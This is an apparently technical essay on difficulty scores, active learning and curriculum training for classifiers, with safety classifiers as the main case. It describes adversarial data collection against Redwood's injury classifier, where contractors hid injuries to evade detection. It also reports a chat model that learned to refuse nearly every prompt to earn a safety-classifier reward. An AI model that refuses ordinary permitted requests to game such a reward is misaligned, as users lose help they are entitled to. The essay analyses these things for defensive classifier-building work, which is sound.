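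For text, the main difficulty is choosing the distance $d$. Replacing one word turns "How do I cook pasta?" into a request for a drug recipe, so counting changed words would put almost every short request near the boundary. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes a curriculum of counterfactual images, but scores each image by one minus the model's probability for its target label rather than by the size of the edit.

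The remaining score measures disagreement among human annotators, either as one minus the share who chose the most popular label or as the entropy of their votes. Each additional annotator adds the cost of labeling every example again, and small panels are unreliable. Three annotators will agree unanimously 25% of the time on a request that splits people evenly, and will disagree 27% of the time on one where 90% of people agree.

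Annotators can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the item. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement came largely from stable habits of individual annotators and from consistent patterns of agreement between them. Vague instructions are another cause. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) rewrote the rules for one political-science coding task, adding definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Under the old rules, agreement among three coders was about 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so many of the texts would have looked borderline. Under the new rules, agreement rose to about 0.64.

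### Five examples under these scores

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) divides hard examples into mislabelled, outlying and atypical ones. To compare the scores, suppose a safety classifier has trained for four epochs on data that include these requests:

- easy: "How do I cook pasta?", labelled harmless;
- borderline: the parent's question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, labelled harmless;
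- mislabelled: "How do I feed a cat?", labelled harmful;
- rare exception: a request for stolen card numbers, in slang that occurs only twice in the data, labelled harmful;
- confident error: "How do I kill a Python process?", correctly labelled harmless, which the classifier considers 95% likely to be harmful.

The numbers are illustrative. The second model is a stronger one that has not trained on these labels.

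| Request | Entropy (bits) | Loss | Loss under second model | Disagreement of five models | $\mu$ and $\sigma$ | Judges who support the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.92, 0.07 | 10 of 10 |
| Borderline | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.50, 0.04 | 5 of 10 |
| Mislabelled | 0.29 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0 | 0.13, 0.10 | 0 of 10 |
| Rare exception | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.4 | 0.29, 0.21 | 10 of 10 |
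| Confident error | 0.29 | 3.00 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11, 0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Entropy and ensemble disagreement identify both the borderline request and the rare one but don't distinguish between them, whereas training dynamics do. The probability of the rare request's label was 0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.60 after the four epochs, while the probability of the borderline request's label stayed between 0.44 and 0.54. A large network might eventually memorise the borderline label too, in which case that label's probability would also rise.

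The current model's loss is 3.00 for both the mislabelled request and the confident error, and training dynamics barely separate them. The second model's loss does separate them, at 3.91 for the mislabelled request and 0.11 for the confident error, but on its own it makes the confident error look easy. Subtracting the second model's loss from the current model's gives 2.89 for the confident error, 0.29 for the rare exception, nearly zero for the easy and borderline requests, and about −0.9 for the mislabelled one. Examples with a high difference are the kind that Weinshall and Amir recommend training on. The subtraction fails if the second model also reacts to the word "kill".

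Judges identify the borderline and mislabelled requests but give the other three full support. The current loss separates those three, so both scores together distinguish all five requests, which no single column does reliably.

Real labelling errors are often hard to spot. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* points out that people are more likely to mislabel a car as a truck than as a dog. If the mislabelled example is also near the boundary, its loss does little to reveal the error.

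### Fixed scores and recomputed scores

A designer can score the examples once before training or rescore them as the model changes. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), on reinforcement learning of language models, takes the second approach, defining a problem's difficulty as one minus the current model's success rate and tracking it across checkpoints. Scores can go out of date quickly. The rare request in the table went from a $q$ of 0.05 to 0.60 in three epochs. Rescoring a whole dataset takes about a third of the computation of training on it for an epoch, because rescoring needs only the forward pass and the backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation.

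Scores from the current model can also perpetuate its mistakes. A self-paced schedule that trains only on requests with a loss below 1 would leave out the Python request, whose loss is 3.00. If included, that request would have a gradient weight, $1-q$, of 0.95, the highest of any correctly labelled request in the table. Meanwhile, the model would train on requests such as "How do I kill a person?", which it already classifies correctly and which may strengthen the association between "kill" and harm. The Python request's loss could then be higher at the next rescoring.

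Selecting high-entropy examples doesn't help, because the Python request has an entropy of only 0.29. The exclusion becomes permanent if the threshold never rises or training ends too soon. In Hacohen and Weinshall's schedule, the pool of available examples grows to include the whole dataset, so a bad self-taught score only delays when an example is used. With other schedules, drawing part of every batch at random from the full dataset would give excluded examples a chance to be used.

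Some recomputed scores also contain sampling noise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines difficulty labels based on how often a language model solves a problem in 32 attempts. Labelling the problems twice with the same model produced two sets that overlapped by 80% (shared members divided by all members of either set), compared with 75% for models from different training runs. Resampling alone therefore reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between runs. A classifier that outputs a probability doesn't have this sampling noise, but its scores still depend on the random seed.

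### Agreement across seeds and architectures

In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 40 copies of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and compared scores averaged over one set of five runs with scores averaged over another. Depending on the score, the median image's rank changed by 3–10% of the full ranking. When they split the dataset into an easy half and a hard half, 5–20% of the images switched halves. Scores for difficult images generally varied more between runs, which makes near-boundary examples harder to identify reliably.

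The choice of formula mattered less, since a single component accounted for about 85% of the variation across the scores. A score that takes little compute can therefore often replace one that takes more. The weakest correlations were still above 0.6 and involved agreement among an ensemble's outputs, a score that doesn't use labels.

Changing the architecture shifted the scores of many images, and the scores of eight images were enough to tell a ResNet from a VGG, another type of image network. Those eight were visibly harder than the images whose scores stayed the same. Smaller changes affect scores less. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) reports that prediction depth, which measures how many layers a network needs to settle on its prediction, is highly consistent across seeds and similar architectures. Prediction depth has the usual defect of being high for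 both confusing and mislabelled images.

Language models also agree to some extent on which examples are hard. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) scored preference data and found that examples that were easy for smaller models were likely to be easy for larger ones. *RELIC* (2025) asked models whether a string belonged to a given formal language, and most agreed on which strings were hard. Two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and mini, differed from the rest, probably because they were biased towards answering yes. Such a bias moves the decision boundary and so changes which examples are near it.

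### Whether people and models find the same examples hard

Model-based scores correlate with disagreement among human annotators, but often weakly. Mickus and colleagues compared such scores with annotators' entropy and dissent on two collections of sentence pairs, and found rank correlations from 0.18 to 0.44 on one and from −0.02 to 0.25 on the other. Scores that used the majority label generally did better than label-free ones. Toborek and colleagues also found that annotation entropy aligned with average loss and mean confidence. On sentiment data, training on the full distribution of annotators' votes instead of the majority label improved the match for some scores, but no correlation exceeded 0.23.

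Those models had around a billion parameters or fewer. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 larger language models the same written rules as three human coders, for 14 classification tasks. They measured disagreement among the models on a scale from 0 to 0.5. In the seven tasks with more reliable human coding, disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. This is consistent with the weak correlations, since two groups can differ on average while their individual items overlap heavily. It suggests that a panel of language models is a useful first screen for borderline texts. The panel should leave out weak models, because two of the smallest did worse under the longer, clearer rules.

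Studies of puzzles measure a different kind of human difficulty, since a puzzle that most people fail can still have an indisputable answer. In *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people solved, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed. Conversely, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 83% of people found the word "loll" in puzzles where models missed it 98% of the time.

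Human difficulty ratings may also stay useful for longer as a model trains. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained simple probes to predict difficulty from the internal states of language models. As one model improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning, the probe for human-rated difficulty grew stronger, while the probe for difficulty derived from language models' performance grew weaker.

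### Choosing a score

When labels are clean, a good default score is the cross-validated margin, averaged over several seeds and preferably computed with the architecture that the team will train. Examples with small absolute margins are near the boundary. Examples with large negative margins are also worth training on, because their labels can be trusted and the model is getting them wrong.

When labels are noisy, a high loss is a reason to check an example before training on it. The team can send several judges the examples where a cross-validated model confidently disagrees with the label, along with a sample of the examples near $q = 0.5$. The team should keep an example in the near-boundary set only if the judges also disagree with one another, or if they agree on a label but the models remain uncertain.

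When there are no labels yet, the best score to start with is the average entropy of several different models. A panel of language models with written rules can provide it cheaply if their probabilities or repeated answers are available. The team should also label a random sample, because no label-free score will find the requests that all the models get confidently wrong.

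## Obtaining near-boundary examples, with safety classifiers as the case

If a team's log of ordinary requests contains too few borderline examples, the team can search a larger unlabelled pool for more, create them by editing existing requests, or ask people or models to write requests that the current classifier gets wrong.

### Selecting from an unlabelled pool

Active learning begins with a large unlabelled pool and a small labelled set, which may be empty. The team trains a classifier on the labelled set, uses it to choose a batch from the pool, pays annotators to label the batch, and retrains with the new labels added. It repeats this until the labelling budget runs out. Uncertainty sampling, the best-known rule for choosing the batch, takes the examples whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.

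This rule tends to fail in the first few rounds, which researchers call the cold-start problem. Suppose a safety classifier is trained on ten labelled requests, and the three harmful ones all mention drugs. Its boundary roughly separates requests about drugs from everything else, so the requests in the pool it is most uncertain about are questions about pharmacies and cough syrup. Labelling these refines a boundary that is in the wrong place and teaches the classifier nothing about threats or fraud.

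*Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) compared seven active-learning methods with random selection on several image collections, adding between one and ten labels per class in each round. All seven did about as well as random selection or worse.

Images close to a well-trained network's boundary are a poor choice for a barely trained network, even when they are identified accurately. Hacohen and colleagues tested whether uncertainty sampling does badly at this stage because the network can't yet estimate its own uncertainty. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its margins to choose images for a new network. Choosing the images with the smallest margins worked even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling. They suggest that the ordinary methods did less damage because their unreliable scores made the selection closer to random.

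Their own method, TypiClust, selects typical examples instead. It first trains a network without labels to represent the images, then sorts the pool into clusters, one for each label the team will have after the next batch. It picks one image from each of the largest clusters that have no label yet, choosing the image with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours. A classifier trained on ten labelled CIFAR-10 images chosen this way, along with the unlabelled images, reached 93.2% accuracy, which they report as a 39.4% improvement over random selection. Uncertainty sampling did worse than TypiClust with small labelling budgets but better with large ones.

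Their theory explains the switch with two regions of data that a learner handles separately. In one of their examples, 80% of the data are in an easy region and 20% in a hard one, where each label does a tenth as much. With $m_1$ labels in the easy region and $m_2$ in the hard one, the error is

$$0.8\,e^{-m_1} + 0.2\,e^{-0.1\,m_2}.$$

Differentiating the error shows that another easy label lowers it at a rate of $0.8\,e^{-m_1}$, and another hard label at $0.02\,e^{-0.1\,m_2}$. The easy label is 40 times as valuable at the start, but its value falls much faster. If the labels follow the 80:20 split, the two are equally valuable when $m_1+m_2 \approx 4.7$, and after that an extra label lowers the error more in the hard region. The units are arbitrary, so on a real task the switch could come after fifty labels or fifty thousand. "Hard" here also means slow to learn, so the theory supports uncertainty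 sampling only if the uncertain examples come from slow-to-learn regions.

Because the switching point depends on the task, *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes testing for it. The test compares the effects of typical and atypical examples with those of random ones, and the result determines whether to use a low-budget or a high-budget method. Substituting other selection methods in the comparison didn't change that decision.

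### Redundant batches

Uncertainty sampling scores each example separately. If 300 parents ask about mixing household cleaners in slightly different words, the 200 most uncertain requests may come almost entirely from this group, and most of the labels will be redundant. Retraining after every label would solve this, because after the first few labels the classifier would no longer be uncertain about the rest. But the MIT course notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* list the size of modern models as a practical obstacle to retraining that often. Teams therefore label in batches, and Citovsky, DeSalvo and colleagues warn in *Batch Active Learning at Scale* that the risk of redundancy grows with batch size.

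A common remedy is to cluster the candidates and take a few from each cluster. Clustering also matters when selecting typical examples, which tend to resemble one another. TypiClust did poorly when Hacohen and colleagues removed the clustering step.

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) summarises a procedure that Google used to detect unsafe advertisements. A language model first labels the whole pool from a written prompt with few or no examples. The team then clusters the advertisements, finds where the two labels overlap, and sends only those cases to experts. After fine-tuning the model on the experts' labels, the team repeats the search and tracks how closely the model agrees with the experts. Google reduced about 100,000 labels to between 250 and 450, a 220- to 400-fold reduction, which is smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction in the title.

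Choosing confusing examples apparently worked even with only a few hundred labels, probably because the language model could already roughly locate the boundary before any expert labelled anything. General pretraining may not be enough to make this work. Hacohen and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on features from networks pretrained without labels, and typical examples still did best at low budgets.

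### Editing a request until its label changes

Uncertainty sampling can't find requests that are missing from the pool, and it misses those the classifier gets confidently wrong. Editing existing requests can produce both kinds. An annotator changes a labelled request as little as possible to reverse its correct label, while keeping the text natural. A second annotator should label the new version without seeing the original. Researchers call such edits counterfactually augmented data when they train on them. Contrast sets are similar edits that experts write mainly for testing.

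The request "Write an anonymous letter threatening my landlord about the heating" is harmful, but replacing "threatening" with "reminding" makes it harmless. Suppose a simple classifier adds up one weight per word, with every weight starting at zero, so it gives both versions a 0.5 probability of being harmful. In one training step on both versions, the harmful one raises the weight of each of its words by half the step size, and the harmless one lowers the weights of its words by the same amount. The changes cancel for every shared word, so the classifier raises the weight of "threatening" and lowers that of "reminding" without learning to treat "landlord" as a sign of harm.

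The cancellation can also discard useful evidence. In ordinary traffic, a request for an anonymous letter may be some evidence of bad intent, but "anonymous" appears in both versions, so its weight stays at zero. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found this effect in a toy model and in two crowdsourced datasets. Training on edited pairs taught models the features that annotators had changed, but could prevent them from learning other reliable features. It could also strengthen misleading associations already in the data. For example, if annotators keep using the word "threatening", a classifier may start to flag questions about how to report a threatening letter.

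Training with edited data has had mixed results. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, cite earlier work in which models trained on edited documents generalised better to new domains. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested the method on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Adding edited examples to a small original set improved generalisation, but adding a similar number of ordinary examples helped just as much. The improvement coincided with a greater variety of word sequences. In some cases the edited data made models less robust on difficult test examples.

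If editing a sentence takes as long as writing a new one, ordinary examples are at least as good a use of annotators' time, unless the team knows which misleading feature it wants to remove. More varied edits may also help. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) uses a model to generate edits intended to change meaning in many different ways, then filters the results.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes training a safety classifier on paired prompts. The Qwen Team paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the classifier wouldn't associate the verb "make" with harm. But the classifier can still tell these two prompts apart by the word "bomb" alone. "How to make a bath bomb" would be a better match for the first prompt, because it also contains "bomb" but is harmless.

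### Writing examples that the current model gets wrong

In adversarial data collection, a worker sees the current model's predictions and tries to write an example that the model gets wrong. Other workers check the correct answer, the team trains a new model on the collected examples, and the next round targets that model. This method also finds mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. Earlier studies found that people had more trouble fooling models after each round.

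Kaushik and colleagues tested the method in a randomised experiment on question answering, in which a model searches a passage for the answer to a question. They randomly assigned workers either to write questions that would fool one of two language models, BERT or ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. All the groups saw the same passages and received the same base pay, with a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each condition.

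Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa, a third language model, scored 6 to 10 percentage points higher on three such tests when trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary questions. But BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 other datasets when trained on ordinary questions, often by more than ten points.

On HotpotQA, one of those 12, BERT answered 41% of questions exactly after training on ordinary questions and 27% after training on questions that had fooled it. Training on a random sample of the adversarial workers' questions, including those that had failed to fool BERT, gave 38%, so most of the drop came from keeping only the questions that fooled it. When the researchers added each set to 23,100 existing examples, BERT scored 43% with the ordinary questions, 34% with the questions that had fooled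 it and 41% with the random sample. Mixing in natural data therefore reduced the gap but didn't close it.

The adversarial questions differed from ordinary ones. In test sets of equal size, only 50 of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary questions. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so the bonus gave workers a reason to avoid asking about them. Questions that needed arithmetic were more common in the adversarial set. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an existing question to edit, which would keep the adversarial examples closer to natural ones.

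### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a classifier that almost never failed to detect when a character would be injured in the next sentence of a story. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, started with 166,210 labelled story excerpts, about 10% of which contained an injury. They added 1,492 adversarial examples that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 paraphrases of such examples by the language model GPT-3, and 4,904 examples that contractors wrote with the help of software. At each stage they removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts, so the amount of training data stayed the same.

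Afterwards, the time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the software and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On ordinary excerpts, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training. With so few misses at the start, this test could hardly have revealed an improvement. The miss rate was low because the system rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2%, which also meant rejecting about a quarter of the harmless sentences. That caused little trouble here, because the story generator could produce another sentence.

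Four months later, Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the original announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples. A colleague had also found a text with a blatant, fatal injury that the classifier gave a 0.10% probability of being injurious.

The collection procedure helps explain this. Contractors could submit an example only if the classifier's estimated probability of injury was below 5% (a margin of −2.9 or lower), and they were told to make the estimate as low as they could. The easiest way was to make the injury indirect or ambiguous. Most of the examples were therefore near the boundary people would draw, but far on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. Training on them exposed the classifier to few blatant injuries described in unusual ways.

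dmz also reported that the classifier was too small to learn the new examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it still labelled more than 99% of the software-assisted validation examples harmless, although most of them contained injuries. Because the team had updated the model only once during the last round, contractors could keep reusing the same simple tactics. The longer search times may partly mean that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of adversarial examples. dmz recommended collecting many small batches, retraining after each one, and rewarding contractors for the worst failures they could find.

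### Why borderline harmless requests are needed

A safety classifier trained only on flagrantly harmful requests and everyday small talk can reach a low training loss just by learning to recognize topics. It will then flag a toxicology student's question along with a poisoner's. Adding harmless requests about sensitive topics to the training data raises the loss for a classifier that relies on topic alone, so it has to learn what else distinguishes the two requests.

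If every question about household cleaners in the training data were harmless, the classifier could learn the opposite shortcut and accept any question on that topic. Each group of borderline harmless requests therefore needs similar harmful requests alongside it.

A similar imbalance arises when a safety classifier provides the reward for training a chatbot. The Qwen Team trained a small chat model with a reward for every answer that Qwen3Guard judged safe. The model's refusal rate on a set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. With a second version of the reward, which also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, still rated 98.1% of the answers safe. The model could easily earn the first reward by refusing nearly everything, but most of those refusals weren't necessary for safety.

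### Deriving a controversial class from two models

The Qwen Team had few human-labelled controversial examples, so it derived the label from disagreement between models. The team split its data into two halves and trained two models on the first, using different ratios of safe to unsafe examples to shift the boundary and make one model strict and the other loose. Both models then labelled the second half, and the team marked an example as controversial if they disagreed. It repeated the process with the halves reversed, so no model labelled its own training data.

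We can calculate which examples this procedure selects for an idealised classifier. Doubling the number of safe examples halves the odds that a request is unsafe, which lowers the score by $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and doubling the number of unsafe examples raises it by the same amount. If a model trained on balanced data gives a score of $s$, the loose model gives $s-0.69$ and the strict model gives $s+0.69$. They disagree when $s$ is between −0.69 and 0.69, where the balanced model's probability is between one third and two thirds. The controversial class is thus a band of near-boundary examples, and the training ratios determine its width. The Qwen Team chose its ratios using a validation set. One passage in its report says that the strict models had extra safe examples. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts the team's preliminary experiment, in which extra safe examples made a classifier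 more permissive.

Users of Qwen3Guard can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The Qwen Team compared both with a two-class version of its 4-billion-parameter model, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. These are the results on three collections of prompts:

| Test collection | Two-class model | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
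| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |

The collections follow different policies, so no single treatment of borderline requests suits them all. A user who knows which policy applies can gain five to ten points by choosing the right mode. But the comparison did not include a two-class model with its threshold adjusted for each collection, which might have gained about as much. On Aegis 2.0, the two-class model did slightly better than either mode.

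The two models may also disagree about requests that people would agree on. A request may fall in the band because its harmfulness depends on context, or because both models classify it poorly. The Qwen Team later used a larger model to correct annotation errors, which raised average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

### Reported error rates

Several reports from 2025 and 2026 give false-positive rates for safety classifiers, meaning the share of harmless material they flag. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes Arbiter, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes its successor, LR-GUARD. *PGuard* (2026) describes a family of classifiers that can check an answer while a chatbot is still writing it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives separate rates for two sets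 of chemistry questions.

| Classifier | Harmless material | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | XSTest prompts | 4.8% |
| LR-GUARD | An over-refusal test | 9.1% |
| PGuard, best version | XSTest and OR-Bench prompts | 6.1% |
| PGuard, other versions | XSTest and OR-Bench prompts | 13.6–15.4% |
| PGuard, all versions | Real text requests | 3.7–5.1% |
| Constitutional Classifiers | MMLU chemistry questions | 1.5% |
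| Constitutional Classifiers | GPQA chemistry questions | 26.1% |

How often questions are flagged depends as much on the test material as on the classifier. The same system flagged GPQA's graduate-level questions about 17 times as often as the easier MMLU questions. When Anthropic's researchers held robustness constant, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions. The researchers concluded that the high rate was mainly due to the classifier's limited abilities. If so, more borderline training data might do little for a small model.

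LR-GUARD's developers report that it flagged fewer harmless prompts than Arbiter on the same test, although its false-positive rate looks worse in the table. They also report that it missed 3.3% of harmful prompts and that 99% of the prompts it flagged were harmful (its precision). Together, these figures imply that the test had between nine and ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. If only 1% of requests were harmful and both error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 10%. The real figure should be higher, because ordinary harmless requests are easier to classify than those in an over-refusal test. Even so, precision and F1 on a mostly harmful test are poor measures of false refusals.

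A low refusal rate can also mean that a model fails to refuse harmful requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), which measures refusals of biology prompts, first gave 19 chat models 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Seven of the models refused between 9% and 73% of these prompts, so their willingness to answer legitimate research questions is weak evidence of good judgement. *Safety for Whom?* avoids this problem by reporting refusals separately for the two sides of its boundary, with 1,539 prompts on each.

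Developers sometimes accept a high false-positive rate on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. (This margin is a band of requests, unlike the margin of a single example.) Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew the classifiers would initially block some benign requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company accepted this in biology because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. A blocked biology request goes to a less capable model, so the user may still get an answer.

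According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic's early data showed the Fable 5 classifiers triggering in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified blocks, and a session can contain many requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Anthropic has since said that it is working to reduce false positives for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Lowering the classifiers' sensitivity would immediately reduce false positives but let more harmful requests through. To avoid that tradeoff, the classifiers have to get better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and training them on borderline examples of both is one way to do this.

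## Choosing the order and pace for a classifier

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled requests for a safety classifier: 600 easy, 250 of medium difficulty, 100 near the boundary and 50 mislabelled. Sorting them by a finished model's cross-validated loss, lowest first, puts the groups in that order. Shuffled training draws every batch at random from the whole set, so throughout training, 100 draws contain about 60 easy requests, 25 medium ones, 10 near-boundary ones and 5 mislabelled ones. Every other schedule changes these proportions.

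### The schedules as algorithms

A fixed easy-first schedule draws each batch from the first $g(t)$ examples in the sorted list, where $g$ is the pacing function and $t$ is the training step. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur describe a pacing function by two numbers. The first, $b$, is the share of the data that is open at the start, and the second, $a$, is the share of training that passes before all of it is open. With $N$ examples and $T$ steps, step pacing stays at $bN$ examples until step $aT$ and then opens the rest at once. Linear pacing adds them steadily:

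$$g(t) = N\cdot\min\left(1,\; b + (1-b)\,\frac{t}{aT}\right).$$

With $b = 0.2$ and $a = 0.8$, the pool starts with the easiest 200 requests, grows by 100 with each tenth of training, and contains all 1,000 after 80% of training. A hard-first schedule applies the same function to the reversed list.

Self-paced learning, which Kumar, Packer and Koller proposed in 2010, replaces the sorted list with a threshold $\lambda$ on the current loss. It looks for model weights $w$ and an on-off switch $v_i$ for each example that minimise

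$$\sum_i v_i\,\ell_i(w) - \lambda\sum_i v_i.$$

For fixed weights, including example $i$ changes this sum by $\ell_i - \lambda$, so it is best to train on exactly the examples whose loss is below $\lambda$. The algorithm alternates between choosing examples and training on them, and raises $\lambda$ over time. An untrained two-class model gives every example a loss of 0.69, so $\lambda = 0.5$ admits no examples until the model has had some training on shuffled data. Setting $\lambda = 0.69$ admits only the examples that the model already classifies correctly.

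Hard-example mining does the opposite and trains on the examples with the highest current loss, for example the top 20 of 100 candidates drawn at random at each step. Loss reweighting keeps every example but multiplies its contribution by a weight that grows with its loss. The weight can be the loss itself or, in the widely used focal loss, $(1-q)^\gamma$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the label and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect.

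A constant mixture keeps the share of near-boundary examples the same in every batch, say at 30%. To use one, the team must first separate the near-boundary examples from the mislabelled ones.

The table shows how each schedule uses the 1,000 requests. Each cell gives the average make-up of 100 draws, rounded, as easy / medium / near-boundary / mislabelled, except for loss reweighting, where it gives shares of the total weight. Step pacing opens the full set at 40% of training, and the self-paced threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.69 and then to 3. For the schedules that use current losses, I assume that the four groups have average losses of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.1 after 10% of training; 0.05, 0.3, 0.7 and 3 halfway; and 0.02, 0.1, 0.6 and 4 at the end.

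| Schedule | After 10% | After 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 60 / 25 / 10 / 5 | 60 / 25 / 10 / 5 | 60 / 25 / 10 / 5 |
| Easy-first, step | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 25 / 10 / 5 | 60 / 25 / 10 / 5 |
| Easy-first, linear | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 86 / 14 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 25 / 10 / 5 |
| Self-paced | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 67 / 28 / 6 / 0 | 63 / 26 / 11 / 0 |
| Hard-first, linear | 0 / 50 / 33 / 17 | 43 / 36 / 14 / 7 | 60 / 25 / 10 / 5 |
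| Hard-example mining | 0 / 25 / 50 / 25 | 0 / 25 / 50 / 25 | 0 / 25 / 50 / 25 |
| Loss reweighting | 47 / 29 / 14 / 11 | 9 / 23 / 22 / 46 | 4 / 8 / 20 / 67 |
| Constant mixture | 47 / 19 / 30 / 4 | 47 / 19 / 30 / 4 | 47 / 19 / 30 / 4 |

These schedules change both when and how often the model trains on an example. Over a whole run with linear pacing, near-boundary requests make up 3% of the draws under easy-first, 18% under hard-first and 10% under shuffling. Mislabelled requests make up 1%, 9% and 5% respectively. A test that compares easy-first with hard-first therefore also compares very different amounts of near-boundary data and label noise.

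### Tests on images and small datasets

The best-known tests date from 2013 to 2021. In their main test, Hacohen and Weinshall trained a modest convolutional network to tell five kinds of small mammal apart, using 2,500 training images and repeating each condition 50 times. When the network saw easy images first, with difficulty scored by a larger network, it learned faster and ended with higher accuracy than with ordinary training. With random difficulty scores it did about as well as with ordinary training, so gradually enlarging the pool of training images didn't by itself explain the gain. Hard-first training did worse than ordinary training, according to Wu and colleagues' summary of the study.

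Self-paced scoring lowered accuracy throughout, especially at the start. Step pacing uses the scores only to pick an easy starting set, yet it did about as well as a gradual schedule. This suggests that most of the benefit comes early. The benefit was larger on harder tasks and smaller, but still significant, for a stronger network on the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets.

Hacohen and Weinshall also found a confounder in their group's earlier work. A small starting pool has much the same effect as a higher learning rate, so a curriculum can seem to help only because the baseline's learning rate was too low. They tuned the learning rate separately for each condition, and the curriculum still helped.

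Wu and colleagues ran a much larger search, training more than 25,000 image classifiers. They combined six families of pacing function with five values of $b$ and six of $a$, which gives 180 pacing functions, and tried each with easy-first, hard-first and random order. They ran each combination three times on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for the equivalent of 100 passes through the data.

Many of the 540 combinations beat the average of ordinary training, but in a search this large some will do so by luck. If averages of three runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of 180 will be about half a point above the mean even when the schedule has no effect. The researchers therefore also trained 540 ordinary networks, grouped them in threes and took the best of the 180 averages. No order or pacing function did significantly better than this baseline. On CIFAR-10, the best average came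 from random order.

Order mattered only when training was very short. It still made no difference at 17,600 steps, half the standard number. At 1,760 steps (about five passes through the data) and 352 steps (about one), easy-first beat ordinary training, but hard-first did not. Random order also consistently beat ordinary training at 352 steps, so part of the gain there came from repeating a smaller set of images.

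Easy-first ordering also won by a large margin when Wu and colleagues scrambled 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the labels. But at 20% and 60% noise, the best pacing functions acted as filters because they never reached the mislabelled examples. At 40% noise, such a filter would have had to start with 60% of the data, a setting the search didn't include. The short-training and noisy-label results also held on larger collections of food photographs.

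Smith and Martinez had already compared easy-first training with filtering directly. On 52 small datasets, they trained neural networks and decision trees in the ordinary way, with an easy-first schedule, with boosting, and after removing every training example with an instance hardness of 0.75 or more. The test data stayed unfiltered. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Neural networks | Decision trees |
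|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.41% | 80.12% |
| Easy-first | 82.32% | 78.62% |
| AdaBoost | 81.72% | 81.52% |
| Filtering | 83.96% | 82.04% |
| Filtering, then easy-first | 83.99% | 82.16% |
| Filtering, then AdaBoost | 84.05% | 84.54% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 82.02% for the easy-first networks.) Easy-first ordering helped the neural networks on 35 datasets and hurt them on 15. It hurt the decision trees, which can't undo a split they made on the easy examples. Once the hardest examples were removed, ordering the rest added almost nothing.

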